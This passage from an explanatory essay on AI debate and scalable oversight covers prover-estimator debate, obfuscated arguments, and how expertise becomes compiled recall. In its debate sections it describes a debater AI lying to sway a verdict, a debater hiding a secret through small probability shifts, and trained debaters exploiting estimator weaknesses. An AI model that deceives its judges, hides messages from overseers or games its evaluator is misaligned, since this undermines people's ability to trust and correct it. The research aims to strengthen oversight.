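Suppose Bob gives her true claim only a 20% chance. With one round of subclaims and *ρ* = 4, the stakes are 1/16 for the first reward, 1/4 for the consistency check and 1 for the person's verdict. His lie raises his first reward by 0.8/16 = 0.05. If he then gives accurate probabilities for the studies, they contradict his 20%, and he loses 0.8/4 = 0.2. If he makes them agree with his 20%, he has to be off by at least 0.8/4 = 0.2 on some study, because the argument is stable. Alice picks that study, a person reads it, and Bob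 again loses 0.2. Either way, he ends up 0.15 worse off than if he had been honest.

The fifty-step derivation is much less stable, because its conclusion depends on every step. Bob can say that exactly one step is false and that he doesn't know which. His estimate for each step is then off by only 2%, but his verdict on the whole derivation is completely wrong, so *ρ* is 50.

### The guarantee and its limits

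Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results. In the first, an honest Alice has a stable argument and knows the answers to all her subclaims. Her expected reward is then at least

1/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹

whatever Bob does, where *d* is the number of rounds of splitting. The second result holds even if her arguments are unstable and obfuscated. For any strategy she uses, there is a Bob who holds her average reward to about that amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. He needs computing power comparable to hers. So if a stable argument for the truth exists, Alice does best by answering correctly.

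The proof keeps Alice's and Bob's computation comparable only if Alice uses few subclaims at a time. Its bound on Bob's computation contains the factor 2³ᵠ, where *q* is the number of subclaims in a round. That factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims and about a billion for ten. A vote over hundreds of studies would therefore have to be split into layers of small votes, and each extra layer shrinks the reward for honesty. The bound is a limit of the proof, and a real Bob might need less computation. The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. The procedure that constructs him needs the true answers at every step, so developers would have to find him by ordinary training.

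Bob must also have the same abilities as Alice. When a reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't, Irving replied that the theory treats them as the same or similar models, and that a stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob can't defend against.

The biggest limit is that many correct arguments are unstable. If every way of arguing for a true claim depends on a long chain of steps, the protocol rejects the claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see this as erring on the side of safety. They suggest that debaters give machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence.

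A claim that a treatment plan is safe is often unstable in this sense. For a patient on six drugs, the plan is safe only if none of the 15 pairs interacts dangerously, so *ρ* is 15. The claim that the plan is unsafe needs only one dangerous pair, such as meropenem and valproate, so its *ρ* is 1. A judge can check 15 pairs, but a safe plan or program is harder to defend in such a debate when its safety requires thousands of separate conditions to hold.

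Barnes made a similar objection in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a summary of the first version. She was impressed by the mathematics but did not think it should change people's minds much about obfuscated arguments, because a judge could always avoid being fooled by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated. The original difficulty was telling those arguments apart from honest ones that are equally long and fragile, and she did not think the protocol solved the 2020 examples.

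### Two follow-ups

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) strengthens the guarantee for the same stable problems. In its protocol, Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. If Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive, she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each one matters.

If Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her and is lying about the majority, at least 17 of the 66 don't support her. Bob has a better than one in four chance of picking one of these, even if he knows nothing about the papers. If she says that 50 of 99 support her, one wrongly counted paper would overturn the majority, so she loses even if she is right.

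Li and colleagues prove that Bob catches a false answer with probability at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ. With 99 papers behind each claim, three levels of claims (*d* = 3) and *ρ* = 4, that is 1 in 64. About 190 repeated debates would catch a false answer 95% of the time, while the full tree of claims has 970,299 endpoints. This guarantee holds for every question, whereas the prover-estimator result holds on average over many questions. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, which makes training harder.

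They also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. Even if Bob is honest and the judge sees the whole tree of claims, they must consult human judgement roughly *ρ*ᵈ times to be reliable. So the stability condition is not specific to one protocol. Li and colleagues suggest that a protocol might avoid it by using Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, or by assuming something about the structure of human judgement.

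Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study what else a debater can do while the verdict stays correct. In the earlier protocol, doubly-efficient debate, the debater Alice can shift every probability she reports slightly up or down according to a secret. In their example, a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe also hints that neglected maintenance caused the damage.

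They prove that if the shifts are small enough, an honest Bob will almost never challenge them, and Alice's chance of winning changes by little more than one percentage point. But the hints add up over the rounds. With the published constants, each shift must be smaller than about 0.04 percentage points, so revealing most of the secret would take on the order of millions of rounds. Holland and colleagues also show that Bob can catch smaller shifts by checking whether Alice's errors tend to be in the same direction over many rounds, though this gives the judge more to check.

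This shows how little the guarantee of a correct verdict covers, though it does not weaken that guarantee and has no direct bearing on obfuscated arguments. Prover-estimator debate probably has the same weakness, since Alice chooses the subclaims and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list hidden information in subclaims as an open problem.

### How often this happens

Nobody seems to have measured how often obfuscated arguments arise. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could construct one for every physics question they were studying. But Barnes told a reader who asked that they had not systematically shown the arguments to other experts to see if they could find the flaws. Irving has since said that later experiments on scalable oversight were too small or too weak in other ways to detect the problem.

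Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained models to play the prover and the estimator on the QuALITY stories, with stronger models judging the final claims. The trained models did not become more truthful. According to Guan and Hou, the models settled into uninformative strategies or exploited the estimator's weaknesses, and the failure was not merely a matter of scale. The claim about scale is hard to establish with copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. Before any training, the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability. Guan and Hou also trained it to match the judge's verdicts instead of giving it the payoffs in the protocol. The experiment shows that the incentives do not work automatically, but Guan and Hou did not count obfuscated arguments.

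### Whether real arguments are sturdier

A more hopeful view is that most things people have good reason to believe rest on several independent lines of evidence. If so, a debater defending the truth can usually find a stable argument. Brown-Cohen and Irving say they proved, for the first version of the protocol, that a stable argument exists whenever the simplest claims have enough independent evidence.

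Their method is majority voting. Suppose a chain has 50 steps and any one piece of evidence for a step has a 10% chance of being wrong. With one piece per step, the whole chain holds 0.5% of the time. With seven independent pieces per step and a majority vote, each step fails 0.27% of the time, and the chain holds 87% of the time.

The pieces of evidence must be independent, which is hard to check. If a debater cites ten websites that repeat the same study, they count as one piece of evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a human judge could tell if three pieces of evidence are independent. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a post by somebody who does not work on debate, quotes a concession in the 2025 paper that the protocol's questions to human judges cannot verify independence.

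Barnes thinks the honest debaters in 2020 may have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent evidence. The ball-and-pole question would be a good test of this. A debater could support the energy argument by filming a ball on a string or by simulating the motion, and the two methods would not share an error. Jacob Pfau, who works with Irving, suggests harder cases, such as asking whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another when the judge can't see the proof. The debaters would have to argue from their sense of what makes a proof natural, and he says it is unclear what independent evidence for that would look like.

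Barnes mentions Christiano's example of a model that has learned to translate a language without being taught by translators. The model may translate a sentence correctly but be unable to give a short argument that would convince someone who doesn't speak the language. Barnes and Christiano suspect that human experts are often in this position, justifiably 90% confident in far more conclusions than they could defend in a reasonable time with steps a layperson can check.

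## Is expertise knowledge, or reasoning done in advance?

Experts may be unable to defend a sound conclusion step by step because they worked through the steps long ago and now remember only the result. A **compiled inference** is a conclusion that someone once reached in many steps and now recalls or recognises in one. If much of what experts know consists of compiled inferences, missing knowledge is hard to distinguish from limited reasoning, because an evaluator who lacks a conclusion could either learn it from an expert or work it out herself.

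### What a chess master sees in five seconds

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, gave a master, a strong amateur and a beginner five seconds to look at a chess position, then asked them to set it up from memory. On positions from the middle of real games, with about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the researchers put the same pieces on random squares, the master lost his advantage. All three players then did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

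So the master did not have a better memory in general. People can hold only about five items in mind for a few seconds, and Chase and Simon argue that each of the master's items was a familiar group of four or five pieces. A common estimate is that masters have stored about 50,000 such patterns. In a further test, the master recognised four of nine positions as coming from games he knew, but recognising the game barely helped, as he placed 83% of the pieces correctly on those four and 79% on the others.

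Masters also don't seem to win by calculating more. Adriaan de Groot had found earlier that they consider about as many moves as weaker players do, but better ones. Chase and Simon concluded that practice had replaced slow, conscious deduction with fast perception. Their experiment shows that skilled players have stored patterns, but not that the patterns began as deductions. It also had only one player at each level, and later experiments found that stronger players usually have a small advantage on random boards too.

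The result still matters for the fifty-step derivation, in which the evaluator loses track of step 6. A mathematician might recognise steps 6 to 30 as one familiar move and have far less to remember. Her advantage would come from knowing more, though it would look like better working memory.

### How practice replaces working out with remembering

Psychologists have proposed two main accounts of how this happens. In one, from Anderson's *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill* (1982), a beginner starts with facts about a task and has to interpret them each time. Practice then builds the facts into if-then rules and merges rules that always follow one another into a single rule.

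Suppose a trainee pharmacist sees a prescription for meropenem. She recalls that meropenem is a carbapenem and that carbapenems lower valproate levels, so she checks whether the patient takes valproate. After enough prescriptions, she follows one rule and looks for valproate whenever she sees meropenem. She no longer goes through the steps in between and may have trouble listing them.

Logan (1988) argues in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization* that people store the solution each time they solve a problem, and that recalling it eventually becomes faster than working it out. Logan tested this with sums that mix letters and numbers, such as A + 2 = C, which people had to mark as true or false. Beginners count through the alphabet, so each extra step adds about 400 to 500 milliseconds. Participants practised 80 of these problems, seeing each one 72 times over 12 sessions. By the end,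 adding 5 took hardly any longer than adding 2.

In a thirteenth session, participants got problems from the other half of the alphabet, and each step again took them about 400 milliseconds. They had memorised the answers to the earlier problems rather than learned to count faster, so they had to count again on the new ones.

The problems that added 5 were the slowest to work out, and several participants deliberately memorised them first. Logan, who tried the task himself, remembered A + 5 = F by thinking of the psychologist A. F. Sanders. People seem to memorise an answer sooner when working it out takes longer.

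Logan concludes that beginners are held back by "a lack of knowledge rather than a scarcity of resources", which is almost the reverse of a reasoning gap. But his beginners knew the alphabet and could count, so they knew enough to work out each answer, and the knowledge they lacked was the answers themselves.

Researchers disagree about the details. Rickard (1997) found that people had switched completely to memory by about the 60th time they saw a problem, but that their overall speed did not improve along the curve Logan's theory predicts. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997) accepted in *The Role of Examples and Rules* that people come to retrieve answers they used to compute. The difference between merged rules and stored answers matters for experts who evaluate AI outputs, because an expert who has merged rules should also be faster on new cases, while one who has only stored answers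 will have to work out a new case almost as a beginner does.

### Paying for the reasoning once

Computer scientists do something similar on purpose, which they call knowledge compilation. They spend a lot of computing time turning a set of rules into a form that makes later questions easy to answer. Suppose a hospital ward has three rules about four invented drugs.

1. Every patient must get antibiotic A or antibiotic B.
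2. Nobody may take A with C.
3. Nobody may take B with D.

A patient cannot take both C and D. No rule mentions the two together, but C rules out A and D rules out B, so a patient taking both could not have either antibiotic.

A program can work out all such consequences in advance and add the shortest ones to the list. Here it adds three: patients on C must get B, patients on D must get A, and nobody may take C with D. Any restriction that follows from the original rules together now follows from a single rule on the longer list. A clerk who can't reason about combinations of rules can then look up the answer.

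The longer list can become very large. If there are 20 antibiotics and each clashes with one other drug, the ward starts with 21 rules. For each antibiotic, a derived rule can mention either the antibiotic itself or the drug that clashes with it, which gives 2²⁰ versions of the first rule. With the 20 clashes, the complete list has 1,048,596 rules. Adnan Darwiche and Pierre Marquis compared many compiled forms in *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (2002), and forms that answer more kinds of question quickly tend to take up more space.

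Compiling answers in advance saves time only if people ask the questions often enough. If a specialist needs 20 hours to write a table of drug interactions, and the table cuts the time to check a plan from 30 minutes to one, the table has saved more time than it took to write by the 42nd plan. A question that will come up only once is quicker to reason out when it arises. *Program Distillation* (2026) applies compiling to language models, turning what a model can do into ordinary programs that run without the model.

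### Teaching a model to skip its reasoning

Language models can also learn to answer directly where they previously reasoned step by step. *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tried this with a model judge that compares two answers. The slow version of the judge lists criteria, scores the answers on each one separately, and averages the scores. Yu and colleagues ran it on nearly 20,000 pairs of answers and kept only the pairs on which it gave the same verdict when they swapped the order of the answers. They then trained the same model, Llama-2-70B, to give those verdicts directly.

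The next table shows how the judges did on 273 test questions.

| Judge | Tokens written per verdict | Agreement with people | Verdict changed when the order changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, immediate verdict | 4 | 32.0% | 56.7% |
| Criterion by criterion | 2,118 | 49.1% | 30.4% |
| Trained to skip the criteria | 4 | 58.4% | 12.2% |

The trained judge did better than the slow judge it had learned from, probably because the researchers had discarded the slow judge's least reliable verdicts. It also beat the slow judge on a second set of questions that was less like its training data.

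The method failed on the arithmetic problems in GSM8K. The model solved 52.8% of them when it wrote out its reasoning and 7.1% after training to answer directly, about the same as a model that answered directly without this training. Wrong training answers are unlikely to be the whole explanation, since 57% of the answers were right. It may be easier to train a model to judge quality directly because the same few criteria keep coming up. Each arithmetic problem has its own numbers and steps, so the model has less to reuse.

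Later methods remove the written steps gradually. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied this with counting tasks in which a model adds as many as 25 numbers one at a time and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. The model first learns to write every intermediate result. The researchers then remove more and more of these results until the model gives the final answer directly.

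This can work even when the answer is too hard to learn directly. One example is parity, in which the model must determine whether an odd number of certain hidden positions contain a 1. Learning parity from questions and answers alone is computationally hard, but Tsilivis and colleagues prove that a simplified model can learn it with the steps written out and still solve it as the steps are removed. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) has a related result in which the number of training stages grows only as the logarithm of the number of positions that matter.

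But as the models in the counting experiments wrote fewer steps, they got worse at sequences drawn differently from those in training. Some had apparently learned shortcuts that worked only on familiar sequences. Logan's participants had a similar problem when they moved to the other half of the alphabet. A developer who trains a fast judge from a slow one should therefore keep the slow one for outputs unlike those in the training data.

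### Sorting a model's errors into two kinds

If training can turn reasoning into recall, it is hard to tell whether a model's error came from reasoning or recall. One simple test is to ask each question twice, once with written reasoning and once without. If the model is right only with written reasoning, we might say it had the facts but needed to work through the steps. If it is wrong both times, we might say it lacked the facts.

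Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison throughout training in *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?* (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers.) Their models learned to reason before each action in tasks such as simulated housework, and the researchers also forced them to act without written reasoning. Actions with and without reasoning improved together, and the advantage of reasoning first stayed about the same.

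Training a model to reason also taught it to act well without reasoning. Many errors that the simple test would have classed as reasoning errors early in training were gone by the end. The models also became less responsive to reasoning. When Liu and colleagues swapped in a chain of thought that supported a different action, later versions were more likely to stick with the action they would have taken without it. The researchers then trained models only on the reasoning, and not on the final action, for a random share of the training examples. These models usually did better on unfamiliar tasks, which suggests that the others had learned some shortcuts.

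A second experiment casts doubt on the other half of the test. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, made a small change to a model's internal state just before it answered. On 25 tasks, Llama 3.1 8B was right 46% of the time when it answered directly and 69% when it reasoned first. With the change, its direct answers were right 85% of the time.

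By the simple test, the model needed reasoning for about 23 points of its errors and lacked the facts for the other 31. But the internal change fixed at least 16 of those 31 points without giving the model any text to read, which would mean the model knew more than its answers showed. However, Mehrafarin and Konstas used the correct answer to each question to work out which way to push the model, so some of the improvement may have come from those answers rather than from what the model already knew.

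### If people knew everything that follows

A reasoning gap is possible only if somebody can know the premises of an argument without knowing its conclusion. This cannot happen in the standard logical model of knowledge, which the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka developed in the 1960s. In that model, a person knows a statement if it is true in every situation that fits her information. A mathematical theorem is true in every situation, so everybody in the model knows every theorem. Shannon's measure of information assumes the same logical omniscience.

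A logically omniscient evaluator would make errors only because of missing or false information, never because of limited reasoning. She would immediately spot a division by zero in a fifty-step derivation, and she would know the factors of RSA-2048.

An account of knowledge that leaves room for reasoning gaps has to limit the total amount of inference, not only the difficulty of each step. If people knew all the obvious consequences of what they know, an evaluator who knew the premises of a 50-step argument made of obvious steps would know the conclusion of step 1, then of step 2, and so on to step 50.

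The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggests in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that what people know depends partly on what they can compute in a reasonable time. The largest known prime number at the time was 2 to the power 43,112,609, minus 1, which has nearly 13 million digits. Nobody knew the next prime, although anyone could describe a way to find it, which is to test each larger number in turn until one is prime. Aaronson explains that we know a fast way to write out the digits of the first number and can prove that it works, but we know no such way for the second.

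Polynomial time, the usual standard for fast computation, is too loose for a human evaluator. Checking fifty easy steps meets that standard, but she can still make a mistake. Her limits should be defined by the time and memory she actually has, as in the theory of usable information.

### Facts that spare an inference

With limits like these, knowing a fact can replace reasoning. Mathematicians call a proven statement that they reuse in later proofs a lemma. Suppose an AI system claims that the numbers from 1 to 1,000 add up to 500,500. An evaluator who checks this by adding needs 999 additions and will probably make a mistake. An evaluator who knows that the numbers from 1 to *n* add up to *n*(*n* + 1)/2 needs one addition, one multiplication and one division.

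The formula follows from the rules of arithmetic, so an ideal observer would already know it. She can find it with one search, and it corrects her verdict. The search closes a reasoning gap, as looking up the effect of a higher valproate dose would have done. But she needs good reason to trust the lemma, and a lemma from the AI system whose answer she is judging may be as unreliable as the answer.

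An explanation can also replace missing knowledge. If she has never seen the formula, somebody can show her that 1 + 1,000 is 1,001, that 2 + 999 is also 1,001, and that there are 500 such pairs. This uses only arithmetic she already knows. A longer explanation could replace more missing knowledge. Physicists who could not answer GPQA's chemistry questions after half an hour of searching could probably have answered many of them after a few years of chemistry lessons, which amount to a very long explanation.

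However, a doctor who doesn't know that meropenem lowers valproate levels can't infer it from what she already knows, because the effect had to be discovered by measuring it in patients. To convince her, an explanation would have to include those measurements or a report of them. A pharmacist's expertise is partly reasoning done in advance and partly other people's observations, which reasoning alone could not supply.

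### Skill that nobody can put into words

The usual remedies may not work at all for some kinds of expertise. Chase and Simon point out that a chess player perceives the board so quickly, and probably so unconsciously, that he cannot describe his perception accurately. Suppose an AI system recommends a move and a master says that it feels wrong. He has no source to quote, and he can't split his judgement into smaller questions for other people to answer, because he did not reach it by answering smaller questions. In chess, an analyst can often find the reason by working through the possible replies, but other fields may have no equivalent analysis.

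Another person can still use the master's judgement by checking his record. If a developer tests an expert on 100 past cases with known outcomes and she gets 90 right, her true accuracy on such cases is probably between about 84% and 96%. But that estimate applies only to cases like the ones in the test, just as the master's skill didn't extend to random boards.

The other way to pass on this kind of skill is practice. Logan's participants learned their answers by solving the same problems dozens of times, not from a fact sheet or a worksheet. If a skill takes years of cases to learn, the four-condition test would probably show no gain from facts or step-by-step help, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that nothing could help the evaluator.

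### Fixing the evaluator and the budget

These examples show that no fact is always a matter of knowledge or always a matter of reasoning. The distinction is clearer once we specify who is judging and how much time she has. If an evaluator doesn't know the formula for the sum and has two minutes, she has a knowledge gap, because only being told the formula would help her in time. If she has an afternoon and a few hints, she can work it out, so she has a reasoning gap. A mathematician who already knows the formula has no gap in either case.

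The distinction also still predicts which remedy will be cheaper. The times in the next table are invented.

| What the evaluator needs to know | Getting it from somebody else | Working it out herself |
|---|---|---|
| Whether meropenem affects valproate | 5 minutes with a pharmacist | Not possible without tests on patients |
| The formula for the sum | 1 minute of searching | 15 minutes with hints |
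| Whether a new fifty-step derivation is sound | Nobody has checked it yet | 2 hours with a list of earlier results |
| Whether a chess position favours White | 1 minute with a master | Days of analysis |

In the first and last rows, someone else has already done the hard work, by measuring blood levels or by playing for years, and the evaluator can use the result with little effort. In the third row, nobody has done this work, so an expert would have to go through the same steps, and help with those steps is more useful than any fact. Only the second row is ambiguous, and there the choice of remedy hardly matters because both are easy to provide.

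The effort a question takes also changes as people store more answers. The first doctors to give meropenem to patients on valproate could not have looked up the interaction. A pharmacist can now name it in seconds. If an AI system proposes a combination of drugs that nobody has tried, she has no stored answer and must reason from what she knows about each drug, just as Logan's participants had to start counting again when they saw new letters.
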